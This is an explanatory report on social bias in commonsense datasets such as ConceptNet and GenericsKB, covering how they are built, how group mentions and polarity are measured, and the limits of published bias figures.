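# Social bias in commonsense reasoning datasets: which groups appear, how often, and what is said about them

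## What commonsense datasets are and how they come to describe social groups

A commonsense dataset is a collection of statements or questions about everyday life that researchers use to train or test AI systems. Most of the content is harmless, such as statements that dew is wet, that houses have rooms, or that someone who spills food will want to mop it up. But everyday life involves people, so the datasets also contain statements about groups such as women, Muslims, lawyers and the British, and some of these statements are prejudiced. Social bias in such a dataset can mean that some groups hardly appear in it, or that the statements about a group lean toward praise or abuse. A model trained on the data can learn either bias. Most audits of these datasets date from before 2025, and many from when researchers still built systems directly on them.

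### Three forms of everyday knowledge

*Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge* (Ilievski, Oltramari and colleagues, 2021) describes commonsense knowledge as information that people typically have and that helps them make sense of everyday situations. It concerns kinds of things rather than particular things. In an example from *Commonsense Knowledge in Wikidata* (2020), it is commonsense knowledge that houses have rooms, but not that the palace of Versailles has 700 rooms.

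In practice, commonsense datasets also include other kinds of knowledge. Do, Li and colleagues (2024), in *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?*, estimated that about 27% of the questions in CommonsenseQA, a popular test of common sense, depended on other knowledge, such as facts from an encyclopedia. Most of the papers they surveyed gave no defining features of common sense, so there is no agreed standard for what such a dataset should include or leave out.

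The datasets come in three main forms. One is the commonsense knowledge base, a stored collection of everyday facts. ConceptNet, for example, stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, so "a dog has a tail" becomes (dog, HasA, tail). *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes a release with over 21 million triples and a core set of 36 relations, including IsA, UsedFor and CapableOf.

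*GenericsKB* (Bhakthavatsalam, Anastasiades and Clark, 2020) is also a knowledge base, but it consists of ordinary sentences. It contains about 3.4 million generics, which are blanket statements about the members of a category, such as "Tigers are striped."

The third form is the multiple-choice question. *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) introduced 12,247 questions with five possible answers each. One asks where on a river a person could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day, and the right answer is a waterfall rather than a bridge or a valley. *SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) introduced 37,588 questions about how people behave and feel. In one, Alex has spilled food all over the floor, and the question is whether Alex will want to taste it, mop up, or run around in the mess.

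### Who writes them

Obvious facts are hard to find in text because people rarely bother to write that a banana is yellow. Linguists call this reporting bias. The first large projects therefore asked people for such facts. The MIT Media Lab started Open Mind Common Sense in 1999, and more than 16,000 volunteers typed over 700,000 English facts into its website (Herdağdelen and Baroni, 2011, *Stereotypical gender actions can be extracted from Web text*). Liu and Singh built the first ConceptNet from those sentences (*ConceptNet*, 2004). By release 5.5, its largest source was Wiktionary, a dictionary written by volunteers, which supplied 18.1 million of its links.

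Paid crowd workers wrote the two question sets, CommonsenseQA and Social IQa. For CommonsenseQA, each worker saw a concept from the knowledge base ConceptNet, such as "river," and three concepts linked to it by the same relation. The worker then wrote a question for each of the three that only that concept would answer. Ten of the 122 writers produced more than 85% of the questions, so the test largely reflects what those ten people consider common sense. For Social IQa, workers started from events in another knowledge base, ATOMIC, such as "PersonX" spilling something on the floor. They replaced PersonX with a first name and wrote the rest of the story, the question and the answers. Other workers then chose the right answer by majority vote.

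GenericsKB was built by filtering 1.7 billion sentences, most of them from a 2001 crawl of .edu websites. The people who wrote those sentences did not know they were contributing to a dataset. *Volunteers created the web* (2005) had already proposed treating people who write web pages as unwitting volunteers.

Recently, researchers have also used language models to write these datasets. *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (2021) used GPT-3 to generate a successor to ATOMIC, with people evaluating the entries instead of writing them.

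These resources also share material. CommonsenseQA takes its concepts from ConceptNet, and the best-rated subset of GenericsKB includes 246,247 short statements generated from ConceptNet and two other databases. A fault in ConceptNet can therefore reappear in resources that draw on it, so audits of different resources that find the same bias are not always independent evidence.

Language models have since replaced most systems that drew on such collections. Speer noted in the slides *ConceptNet in Context* (2020) that none of the top three systems in a 2019 commonsense competition used an outside knowledge source. The datasets are still used as tests and as training material. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) lists CommonsenseQA among the benchmarks for commonsense reasoning. In *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2026) had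 a language model write 83,184 everyday sentences from pairs of concepts in an older human-written set, then fine-tuned 11 models on them. One of these, Llama-3.1-8B, received an overall quality score of 44.7, compared with 27.2 after training on the human-written sentences. The selection procedure scored each sentence for grammar, plausibility and difference from the others, but no step tracked which groups the sentences mention or what they say about them.

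### How a prejudice becomes a fact

Open Mind Common Sense asked volunteers for things everyone understands so well that they take them for granted. A volunteer who thinks everyone knows that lawyers are dishonest can add that belief and still be following the instructions. Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, found the triples (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest) and (church, UsedFor, brain washing) in ConceptNet. Both have the same form as the triple about the dog's tail, and none of ConceptNet's core relations means "some people believe that."

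That missing distinction matters because there is a reasonable case for storing stereotypes. Herdağdelen and Baroni argued that a system which deals with people ought to know what people expect of men and women, whether or not the expectation is right. They worried about stereotypes being "hidden and intermixed" with objective facts, so they asked raters to place everyday actions on a scale from typically feminine (−2) to typically masculine (2), and published average scores for 441 of them. "Become nurse" scored −2 and "catch football" scored 2. Such scores are clearly records of opinion, whereas a plain triple presents the same opinion as a fact about nurses.

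Prejudice can also enter a dataset without any prejudiced contributor. Speer describes how this happened with Wiktionary in the *ConceptNet blog* (2021), in the May 2020 entry for release 5.8. A dictionary can properly record that X is an offensive word for Y, with a warning attached. ConceptNet kept the link between X and Y but lost the warning, so a search for an ordinary word could return a list of hateful synonyms. Release 5.8 filters out definitions that Wiktionary labels as offensive or as slurs. Speer checked many of the results by hand, but could do so only in English and did not claim to have caught everything.

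GenericsKB contains stereotypes partly because it selects sentences by their grammar. Its 27 filtering rules favor sentences that open with a bare plural ("Dogs are...") and discard those about "a man" or "he." These rules help find general truths, but people also state stereotypes in bare plurals. A classifier was meant to filter out the bad sentences. It was trained on the judgments of crowd workers, who decided whether each of 10,000 candidate sentences expressed a "useful, general truth" and were told to reject subjective statements. The two workers who saw each sentence agreed about 70% of the time. Mehrabi and colleagues still found a sentence in GenericsKB that describes lawyers as a registered menace to society.

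Text written by language models also contains social bias. *StereoTales* (2026) examined about 650,000 stories by 23 leading models in ten languages and found more than 1,500 associations between social traits that appeared too often. Recent models are evidently better at recognizing stereotypes in tests than at leaving them out of stories. They do very well on tests of recognizing bias, and one Claude Opus model scored 99.7% on BBQ, a standard test of this kind.

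### What there is to measure

In "lawyers are dishonest," "lawyers" is the group term, a word that names a social group, and "dishonest" is the predicate, which is what the statement says about the group. The statement's polarity, which can be positive, negative or neutral, is negative. Group terms fall into four categories: gender, religion, profession and origin. A first name such as Alex is not a group term, though many names suggest a gender or an origin.

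The harm at issue is mostly representational, which covers insult, distorted portrayal and absence. Kraft and Usbeck (2022), in *The Lifecycle of "Facts"*, contrast it with allocational harm, the unfair distribution of chances and resources. Mehrabi and colleagues start from a narrower definition, in which a system reinforces the subordination of a group, but their count is wider and includes any polarized statement, even praise such as "British people are brilliant." An insult to lawyers therefore counts as much as an insult to Muslims, although few people would call lawyers a subordinated group.

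Counting mentions shows how often a group appears in a dataset. To learn what the statements say about the group, a person or program must also judge how favorable each statement is. Finding out what a model learns from the number and content of these statements requires an experiment on a trained model, since a skew in the data may fade, persist, or grow during training.

Datasets can also be uneven in two ways that are easy to confuse. Take a corpus of ten invented sentences:

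| Sentence | Category | Polarity |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses work in hospitals. | profession | neutral |
| Teachers are patient. | profession | positive |
| Lawyers are dishonest. | profession | negative |
| Bakers get up early. | profession | neutral |
| Plumbers fix pipes. | profession | neutral |
| Pilots wear uniforms. | profession | neutral |
| Farmers grow food. | profession | neutral |
| Women ride bicycles. | gender | neutral |
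| Men cook dinner. | gender | neutral |
| Buddhists visit temples. | religion | neutral |

Of the ten sentences, seven concern professions, two gender and one religion, while none concern origin. This is category imbalance, where some categories or groups have far more examples than others. Eight of the ten are neutral. This is label imbalance, where one answer class has far more examples than the rest.

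The spread of sentences across categories can change without changing the spread of labels, and vice versa. If Hindus, Danes, Peruvians and Kenyans replace the bakers, plumbers, pilots and farmers, the categories have a fairly even three, two, two and three sentences, but eight sentences are still neutral. If the original subjects stay but the nurses and pilots are called brave and the bakers and plumbers rude, the labels become four neutral, three positive and three negative, but professions still have seven sentences.

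Because of the label imbalance, a classifier that always answers "neutral" is right in 80% of cases in the original corpus. The category imbalance makes figures for the small groups unreliable. One in seven profession sentences (about 14%) is negative, but religion has only one sentence, so its negative share is either 0% or 100%, depending on what a single contributor wrote.

### Skewed compared with what?

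Whether a dataset counts as skewed depends on the baseline, and at least three baselines are possible. Suppose a knowledge base holds 1,000 statements about five religions, and 100 of them concern one particular religion. If all five should have equal shares, that religion should have 200 statements, so it has half as many as it should. If shares should match the population, and its followers make up 5% of the population, it should have 50, so it has twice as many as it should. If shares should match ordinary text, and 10% of the mentions of these religions in ordinary text are of this one, then 100 is the right number.

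Real data can depart from equal shares while matching the real world, or it can depart from both. Kraft and Usbeck report that about 70% of the people in Wikidata, a large general knowledge base, are men and 20% are women, which matches neither equal shares nor the population. A list of US presidents that contains only men is accurate but far from equal shares. Kraft and Usbeck would still not want a system to reason from it, because the system might conclude that women cannot become president. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) finds a similar split in research on what language models write. Some evaluations look for known stereotypes and others for departures from real-world figures, and most do only one.

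The right comparison for a group's share of a dataset depends on the purpose. Equal shares make sense for checking whether a model has seen enough examples of each group. Population shares make sense for checking whether the dataset resembles the world, though someone must first decide which population to use. Comparing the dataset with ordinary text shows what its makers added to the unevenness already in their sources, but it uses that earlier unevenness as the standard.

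Mehrabi and colleagues use equal shares as their standard. They measure representation disparity, the difference between groups in how many statements mention them, as the variance of those counts. The variance is zero only when every group has the same count, so a knowledge base with more statements about teachers than about prisoners is uneven, however many of each there are in the world.

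## How often each group appears in ConceptNet and GenericsKB

Mehrabi and colleagues searched both knowledge bases for 329 group terms. The terms matched over 100,000 triples in ConceptNet and about 30,000 sentences in GenericsKB. Some terms matched nothing, while others matched thousands of statements. Part of this unevenness comes from the list of terms and from what counted as a match.

### The list of terms

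Mehrabi and colleagues took 321 of their 329 terms from *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020), a test of stereotypes about gender, profession, race and religion in language models such as BERT and GPT-2. Of these, 149 were for origin, 120 for profession, 40 for gender and 12 for religion. They added the other eight to fill gaps, and all eight seem to be origin terms, because the published list has 157 different ones. Nearly half of the terms are therefore for origin, and less than 4% are for religion.

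Many of the terms don't name people. About 70 of the origin terms are places, such as Japan and Norway, so a triple about Norwegian fjords would count as a statement about a social group. The religion terms include "church," "Bible" and "Quran," and at least six of the 12 concern Islam. "Prisoner" and "pensioner" are listed as professions. The gender terms include pronouns and family words such as "stepfather" and "bride," but none are non-binary, an omission Mehrabi and colleagues acknowledge.

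The list also misspells some countries, including Colombia ("Columbia"), Sierra Leone ("Sierra Leon") and Eritrea ("Eriteria"). If the search used these spellings, it missed most of the statements about those countries, and a count near zero could be due to the misspelling. "Columbia" may also have matched statements about Columbia University or British Columbia.

Other terms have several meanings. ConceptNet stores words in lower case and often doesn't separate their senses, as Speer and colleagues explain, so the country Turkey can share an entry with the bird. "China" and "Polish" have the same problem. So does "drawer," which the list includes as a profession, although more everyday facts are surely about the piece of furniture. ConceptNet 5.7 distinguished more word senses, but much of its data still consisted of ambiguous words.

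The counts could also change a great deal depending on whether a search for "lawyer" includes "lawyers." Since release 5.5, ConceptNet has kept the two as separate entries, joined by a relation called FormOf. The list gives most groups in the singular, whereas GenericsKB favors sentences that open with a plural.

### How uneven the counts are

The formula for representation disparity, the variance of the counts, is:

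D = [(c₁ − m)² + (c₂ − m)² + … + (cₙ − m)²] / n

Here c₁ is the number of statements that mention the first term, m is the average count, and n is the number of terms. The variance was 141,538 for ConceptNet and 238,277 for GenericsKB. Because variance is in squared units, its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to compare with the average.

| | ConceptNet | GenericsKB |
|---|---|---|
| Matched statements | about 102,000 | about 30,000 |
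| Average per term | about 310 | about 90 |
| Variance | 141,538 | 238,277 |
| Standard deviation | about 376 | about 488 |
| Standard deviation divided by average | about 1.2 | about 5.4 |

Relative to the average count per group, the counts in GenericsKB are more than four times as spread out as those in ConceptNet. The variance is only about 1.7 times as high, but variance also grows with the number of statements, and GenericsKB has less than a third as many matched statements. For example, doubling every count in ConceptNet would quadruple its variance without changing any group's share.

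The averages are approximate because they assume that the calculation included all 329 terms, even those with no matches, and that each statement counted toward only one term. The ranking doesn't depend much on the first assumption, since GenericsKB would be as even as ConceptNet only if its calculation covered just 75 or so terms.

A few very common words probably account for much of GenericsKB's variance. The highest counts among the gender and profession terms reach about 6,000 sentences. A single term with that many would account for a fifth of all matched sentences and contribute about 106,000 to the variance, or 45% of the total. Two such terms would contribute almost 90%. The variance is therefore a poor guide to how often the typical group appears or how many groups are nearly absent. The median count and the number of terms with no matches would be better guides.

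Mehrabi and colleagues showed the spread of counts in box plots, which don't rank the groups. Their code repository, *Commonsense bias*, has a script for analyzing the ConceptNet frequencies in each of the four categories, which others could use to find the groups with the most and fewest triples.

*Im not Racist but* (2023) later adapted their approach to the internal knowledge of language models. It also uses the term "representation disparity", but its definition includes how a system portrays and perceives different groups, so its results are not comparable with these variances.

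### Dictionary entries that count as statements about people

Even when a search finds the right word, the match may not be a statement about the group. Mehrabi and colleagues published word clouds of phrases from ConceptNet triples about the "british" that their classifiers had labeled negative. The phrases include "barking mad," "backpedalling," "blind man's buff" and "accident and emergency." Few of these could be insults to the British. They look like dictionary entries labeled as British English. "Accident and emergency" is the British term for a hospital's emergency department, and "backpedalling" with two l's is the British spelling.

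ConceptNet's HasContext relation links a word to the topic, technical field or regional dialect in which people use it, according to the definition reproduced in *A Data-Driven Study of Commonsense Knowledge using the ConceptNet Knowledge Base* (2020). For example, it links "arvo," an Australian word for afternoon, to Australia. Wiktionary, ConceptNet's largest source, routinely labels words by region.

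The *en british* entry in ConceptNet 5.8 supports this explanation. It names the English Wiktionary among its sources and lists terms with a British context, including "flick knife," "high street" and "sellotape." The first 20 terms on that list do not include "barking mad" or "backpedalling," so the idea that those two entered the same way is still an inference.

Nine of the first 20 "types of british" in the entry are inhabitants of the Channel Islands, with separate items for tiny islands such as Herm and Jethou. The entry also classifies the British as "pansies," an insult. A count of triples gives equal weight to the insult, the islanders and the sticky tape.

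Dictionary labels that mark words as British probably inflate the British count relative to groups that have no labeled variety of English. Australians, the Irish and the Scots may gain triples in the same way, while Laotians and Paraguayans are unlikely to. If so, some of the disparity in ConceptNet reflects how dictionary editors label words. These triples also affect the polarity figures for the groups that gain them.

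The word cloud for "female" includes "admonitrix" and "arbitrageuse," the feminine forms of "admonisher" and "arbitrageur." Dictionary definitions may have linked these words to "female." A dictionary would probably define an admonitrix as a female admonisher, but an admonisher as someone who admonishes, with no mention of "male." If the links did arise this way, "female" gained triples because men are the default in dictionary definitions.

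### Groups that people don't bother to name

Such definitions are an example of reporting bias, the habit of leaving out the obvious. Writers tend to mention a person's gender, race or religion when it differs from what they assume is normal. In *Introducing MARB*, Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez (2025) compare two captions from a collection of image captions, one describing "a little girl" and the other "an Asian girl," both in pink dresses. They suggest that the first caption's writer took it for granted that a little girl is white. Linguists call the attribute that needs mentioning "marked" and the assumed default "unmarked."

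Counts of group names in a knowledge base are hard to interpret because a sentence can be about a group without naming it. For example, "People put up a tree in December" describes a Christian custom, but a search for "Christian" would not find it. A group may have a low count because contributors ignored it or took it for granted, and a high count because they wrote about it as ordinary or kept pointing it out as unusual. Any of these explanations could still apply when two groups have equal counts.

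The effect appears in news text, though a group's size also influences how often it is named. Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez measured how often a racial term came before "person," "woman" or "man" in 20 billion words of online news. "Black" came before about 16 in every 1,000 uses of "woman," and "white" before about five, although white Americans greatly outnumber Black Americans. "Asian" was nearly three times as common before "woman" as before "man."

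The rank correlation between these frequencies and US census figures was 0.67, so larger groups generally received more mentions. But the linear correlation was only 0.21 and not statistically significant, so mentions were far from proportional to population. The census figures did not divide racial groups by gender, so the comparison relies on the assumption that the racial mix is the same among women and men.

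### Testing language models for the same habit

Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez built the MARB dataset to test whether language models have learned this pattern. They took 28,500 sentences from a web corpus, with 9,500 each for "a person," "a woman" and "a man," and inserted a term for race, queerness or disability into copies of each one. For example, "I was talking to a woman" becomes "I was talking to a trans woman." The full set has 940,500 altered sentences.

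Perplexity is higher when a sentence's words are harder for a model to predict. The correlation r summarizes how the added term changed perplexity across the sentence pairs, taking into account both the direction and the relative size of the changes. It is 1 if the term raises perplexity in every pair, 0 if increases and decreases balance, and −1 if the term lowers it in every pair. A lower r therefore means that the term is more predictable to the model.

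They tested the racial terms on three older models, BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, and the terms for queerness on versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma with seven or eight billion parameters. They did not test the disability terms. Every r was positive, as one would expect, since most sentences about people mention none of these attributes. The results for race were as follows:

| Added term | BERT, woman | BERT, man | ALBERT, woman | ALBERT, man | RoBERTa, woman | RoBERTa, man |
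|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| black | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Hispanic | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| white | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

"White" is one of the most expected terms, and "Hispanic" is the least expected. If white people were simply the default that nobody names, "white" should be among the least expected. Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez point out that American discussion of race often concerns only Black and white people, which would make both words more probable for the models.

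Gender has a much clearer effect. In 11 of the 12 comparisons in the table, the models assigned the racial term a higher probability with "woman" than with "man," and the gap was widest for "Asian." The exception is "white" in BERT, where the difference is tiny. Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez suggest that being a woman is itself a marked attribute, which makes further labels more likely.

The gender gap also appeared with the terms for queerness, most clearly in Mistral. For "bisexual," r was 0.32 with "woman" and 0.62 with "man." For "transgender," r was 0.62 with "woman" and 0.92 with "man." In Llama and Gemma, most values were above 0.9, so they could differ only slightly.

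Mistral and Llama gave opposite results for one default, "allosexual." The word means not asexual, so it describes most people, but few would think to mention it. The theory predicts that it will be less expected than "asexual." This held for Mistral, where r was 1.00 for "allosexual" and 0.74 for "asexual," but not for Llama, where the values were 0.78 and 0.96.

The measure also depends on wording. RoBERTa is case-sensitive, and its overall r was 0.89 for "Black" but 0.72 for "black." Both spellings refer to the same people, yet this difference is about as large as RoBERTa's difference between Asian women and Asian men. Adding a word also lengthens a sentence, which can itself change the perplexity. Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez removed the shortest sentences to limit this problem but could not eliminate it.

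MARB did not test ConceptNet or GenericsKB, so the size of the effect there is unknown. GenericsKB is probably more affected than the part of ConceptNet written by Open Mind Common Sense volunteers, because its sentences come from web pages.

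## How positive or negative the statements in ConceptNet and GenericsKB are

Mehrabi and colleagues used two automatic classifiers to measure how favorable the matched statements are to the groups they mention. Each classifier labeled fewer than one in 20 ConceptNet statements positive or negative, but more than one in three GenericsKB sentences. The classifiers' labels often differ from people's. Even a correct label shows only whether a statement is favorable or unfavorable, not whether it is biased.

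### From a triple to a percentage

The classifiers work on sentences, so Mehrabi and colleagues turned each ConceptNet triple into one. The triple (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest) would become something like "lawyer is related to dishonest."

They then masked the group term, hiding it from the classifier. A classifier can learn prejudices from its training text, and might label "Muslims eat lunch" negative because of the word "Muslims." With the term masked, a predicate gets the same label whichever group it describes. But masking also hides some stereotypes. "Stay at home with the children" gets the same label for women as for men, although it is a stereotype only about women.

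Each classifier labeled every masked sentence positive, negative or neutral. From the labels, Mehrabi and colleagues calculated two overgeneralization rates for each group:

positive rate = 100 × (statements about the group labeled positive) / (all statements about the group)

negative rate = 100 × (statements about the group labeled negative) / (all statements about the group)

If a knowledge base has 200 statements about bakers, of which 12 are positive and 8 are negative, the positive rate is 6% and the negative rate is 4%. Mehrabi and colleagues call a high positive rate favoritism and a high negative rate prejudice. The two rates are calculated separately, so a group can score high on both. A group with no statements has no rate, since the formula would divide by zero.

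They measured how much the groups differ by taking the variance of each rate across groups, as they had done with the number of statements.

### Sentiment and regard

Mehrabi and colleagues measured sentiment with VADER, a program that scores the emotional tone of a text from a word list. The list contains about 7,500 words, abbreviations and emoticons (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014). Ten people rated each entry from −4 to 4, and its score is the average of their ratings. "Okay" scores 0.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. The program combines the scores of the words in a sentence, adjusts for features such as negation and exclamation marks, and rescales the result to run from −1 to 1. Mehrabi and colleagues counted a sentence as positive if it scored 0.05 or higher and negative if it scored −0.05 or lower. The neutral range is so narrow that one rated word usually moves a sentence out of it.

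On tweets, the kind of text VADER was made for, its scores followed the average judgment of 20 people about as closely as an individual rater's did, and it sorted tweets into positive, neutral and negative better than individual raters did. But converted triples lack the emphatic capitals and exclamation marks found in tweets, and often have only one word that could carry emotion. A word list also can't distinguish between a word's senses. Hutto and Gilbert give the example of "catch," which is negative when it means a hidden drawback in a contract but not when it means the fish a boat brings in. This probably explains why "accident and emergency," the hospital department, is among the British phrases with negative sentiment.

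Tone can also be the wrong thing to measure. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, found that two popular sentiment tools gave a neutral score to a sentence about someone who had worked as a pimp for 15 years. They proposed measuring regard instead, meaning the esteem that a sentence shows for the group it mentions. The two can point in opposite directions:

| Sentence | Sentiment | Regard for XYZ |
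|---|---|---|
| XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy. | positive | negative |
| XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone. | negative | positive |
| XYZ was very bright and was always helpful. | positive | positive |
| XYZ was a major bully. | negative | negative |

To build a regard classifier, Sheng and colleagues had language models complete phrases such as "The woman worked as" and "The gay person was known for." They replaced the name of the group with "XYZ," and three people labeled each of 360 sentences. Dropping the sentences without a clear label left 302. They trained a version of the language model BERT on 212 of these and tested it on 30. It labeled almost 80% of the test sentences correctly, but with so few of them, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 60% to 90%.

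People's sentiment and regard labels for these sentences correlated closely, at 0.82. The correlation was 0.95 for sentences about how others saw XYZ but only 0.70 for sentences about jobs, because people describe jobs in fairly neutral words even when they look down on them. VADER's scores correlated with people's regard labels at 0.61 overall and 0.54 for sentences about jobs. The lower correlation for jobs is a drawback for Mehrabi and colleagues' audit, because more than a third of its group terms are professions.

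The regard classifier was also not trained on text like that in ConceptNet and GenericsKB. About two thirds of its training sentences were positive or negative, and all of them came from a few templates about reputation and work. Most ConceptNet triples are neutral and have nothing to do with reputation or work.

### The polarized share

Mehrabi and colleagues report the shares of statements labeled positive and negative, and the variance of each share between groups. In the table, the figure in parentheses is the standard deviation, in percentage points.

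| | ConceptNet | GenericsKB |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative by sentiment | 4.5% | 36.5% |
| Positive or negative by regard | 3.4% | 38.6% |
| Variance of positive sentiment rate | 20.4 (4.5) | 172 (13.1) |
| Variance of negative sentiment rate | 4.03 (2.0) | 79 (8.9) |
| Variance of positive regard rate | 3.74 (1.9) | 131 (11.4) |
| Variance of negative regard rate | 8.74 (3.0) | 238 (15.4) |

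Although GenericsKB has far fewer matched statements, it has two to three times as many polarized ones, roughly 11,000 compared with 3,500 to 4,600.

Part of the gap must come from the form of the statements. A ConceptNet triple typically makes a sentence of about three words, as Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues note, while GenericsKB has full sentences from the web, which are more likely to contain a word that VADER rates. People also wrote those sentences because they thought the point worth writing down, and they rarely write down obvious facts, such as that lawyers have offices.

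GenericsKB's filtering may increase its share of negative statements. One rule removes every sentence that contains a negation, so "Lawyers are dishonest" could pass but "Lawyers are not dishonest" could not. The database therefore tends to keep stereotypes and lose sentences that deny them, unless the denial is worded without a negation.

"Muslim" has a particularly high negative rate and "teacher" a high positive one. "British" is high on both, though many of the British entries in ConceptNet are dictionary labels. Its negative phrases include "actual bodily harm" and "antisocial behaviour order," both terms from British law. Gruet (2022), in *‘That’s Just Common Sense’*, a news article from the researchers' university, reports that the data described women more negatively than men, and lists performing artists, politicians, detectives, pharmacists and handymen among the groups described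 negatively. Some of these results may reflect what the job involves, since sentences about detectives are likely to mention murder and sentences about pharmacists are likely to mention disease.

The average rates for the four categories in ConceptNet fit this explanation. Mehrabi and colleagues give the neutral share for each, and the rest is polarized:

| Category | Polarized by sentiment | Polarized by regard |
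|---|---|---|
| Origin | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| Religion | 4.4% | 10.0% |
| Gender | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| Profession | 9.2% | 13.0% |
| Overall | 5.1% | 4.0% |

Professions have the most polarized statements by both sentiment and regard. Origin has the fewest, probably because nearly half of its terms are places and much of ConceptNet's information about places is geographic. Religion looks much worse by regard than by sentiment.

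These category figures are only a rough guide because they are inconsistent with the overall figures. The overall regard figure of 4.0% is possible only if the origin category dominates the average. With that much weight on origin, the overall sentiment figure could not exceed about 3.5%, but the published figure is 5.1%. The variances also conflict. The neutral share is what remains after subtracting the positive and negative shares, so the variances in the earlier table limit its variance to about 43 for sentiment and 24 for regard, but the published values are 82.4 and 71.0. Either there is a mistake somewhere or the calculations covered different groups or triples.

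### The "38.6% of facts" headline

The headline of Gruet's article reported bias "in up to 38.6% of 'facts' used by AI," and a subheading said that more than a third of the facts were biased. The figure is correct only for the roughly 30,000 GenericsKB sentences that matched a group term, 38.6% of which the regard classifier labeled positive or negative. GenericsKB has about 3.4 million sentences, so these labeled sentences make up about 0.3% of it. Most of the others are about things like trees and tigers.

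The 38.6% figure also includes praise, such as a kind remark about teachers. The article mentions that the biases were "both positive and negative," but readers are unlikely to guess this from the headline. The figure comes from GenericsKB, which the article calls a smaller player. For ConceptNet, which it describes as the most widely used database of this kind, the regard figure is 3.4%.

Either resource could contain more bias than these figures measure, because they leave out stereotypes expressed in neutral language and statements about groups missing from the list, such as non-binary people.

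### Do people agree with the labels?

Mehrabi and colleagues checked the classifiers against human judgment. Three crowd workers rated each of 1,000 statements from ConceptNet and more than 500 from GenericsKB as favoritism, prejudice or neither. Precision is the share of the statements a classifier flags that people also consider prejudiced. Recall is the share of the statements people consider prejudiced that the classifier flags. Both have the same numerator, the number of statements that people and the classifier agree are prejudiced, so it cancels out when recall is divided by precision:

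recall / precision = (statements the classifier flags) / (statements people consider prejudiced)

The regard classifier flagged about 2.0 times as many statements as people did in ConceptNet and 2.4 times as many in GenericsKB. The sentiment classifier flagged only about half as many as people did in ConceptNet. The two classifiers clearly don't flag the same statements in ConceptNet, although their totals are similar, at 4.5% for sentiment and 3.4% for regard.

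The sample doesn't justify halving the regard figures to correct them. Mehrabi and colleagues drew statements at random but made sure to include plenty of each type. They presumably chose the types by the classifiers' labels, since no one had rated the statements yet. If so, polarized statements make up a far larger share of the sample than of ConceptNet, and neutral ones, in which a classifier could have missed something, make up a far smaller share.

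Suppose the classifier flags 2,000 of 102,000 statements as prejudiced, and people agree about 1,000 of them. If people would also find prejudice in 1% of the other 100,000, they would flag 2,000 in total, the same number as the classifier, even though they would disagree with half of the classifier's choices. A sample with few unflagged statements would contain hardly any of the cases the classifier missed, which would make the classifier appear to flag almost twice as many statements as it should.

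In a similar check on statements generated by COMET, a model trained on ConceptNet, the regard labels agreed with people's labels 71.6% of the time, and VADER's sentiment labels did so 59.2% of the time. People rated about 56% of these statements neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have done almost as well as VADER. Regard is evidently the better measure, although it still disagreed with people on more than a quarter of the statements.

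### Groups with few statements

A rate based on a few statements can be far from typical by luck, even if every label is right. Suppose that contributors write negative statements about a certain group 20% of the time, and the knowledge base happens to hold ten of their statements. On average two will be negative, but there could easily be none or four. The standard deviation of the observed rate, in percentage points, is:

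100 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the underlying rate and n is the number of statements. The table gives the result for an underlying rate of 20%, which is plausible for GenericsKB, and for one of 2%, which is closer to ConceptNet.

| Statements about the group | Underlying rate 20% | Underlying rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.6 points | 4.4 points |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 0.4 points |

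Some of the variance between groups is noise. The reported variance of the positive sentiment rate in GenericsKB is 172. If every group had the same underlying rate of 20%, chance alone would produce a variance of 160 with ten statements per group, and about 18 with 90 statements per group, the average for GenericsKB. The typical group probably has well under 90 statements, since a few very common words raise the average, so chance likely contributes somewhere between 18 and 160.

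Chance also distorts the comparison between the two knowledge bases, because GenericsKB has fewer statements per group and higher rates of polarized statements, both of which increase random variation. If every group had the average number of statements, with underlying rates of 2% in ConceptNet and 20% in GenericsKB, chance alone would make the variance across groups almost 30 times as high in GenericsKB. The reported variances are eight to 35 times as high. Polarized statements are more common in GenericsKB, but these variances are weak evidence that they are spread more unequally across groups.

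Leaving out groups with fewer than, say, 100 statements would remove most of the noise. Anyone could try this for ConceptNet, because the *Commonsense bias* repository includes the classifiers' output for the masked statements.

### Does "lawyers are dishonest" mean all lawyers?

A sentence such as "lawyers are dishonest" is a generic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations*, generics carry no information about how many members of a group have a property. "Ravens are black", for example, is true despite the occasional white raven. Mehrabi and colleagues treat the sentence about lawyers as a claim about all lawyers, as the term "overgeneralization" suggests, but most philosophers of language would disagree.

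Generics don't mean "most" either. "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" is true, although fewer than 1% of mosquitoes do. "Books are paperbacks" is false, although more than 80% of books are. "Ducks lay eggs" is true but "ducks are female" is false, even though only female ducks lay eggs. Philosophers have proposed many explanations, including that generics describe what is normal for a kind, or that they compare the kind with others, but each has trouble with some of the examples.

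"Lawyers are dishonest" is a generic statement, so one honest lawyer does not refute it. Some ConceptNet triples are even weaker. The triple (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest) means only that the two words are related, which would be true even if people merely joked about lawyers being dishonest. The triple (church, UsedFor, brain washing) is closer to a generic.

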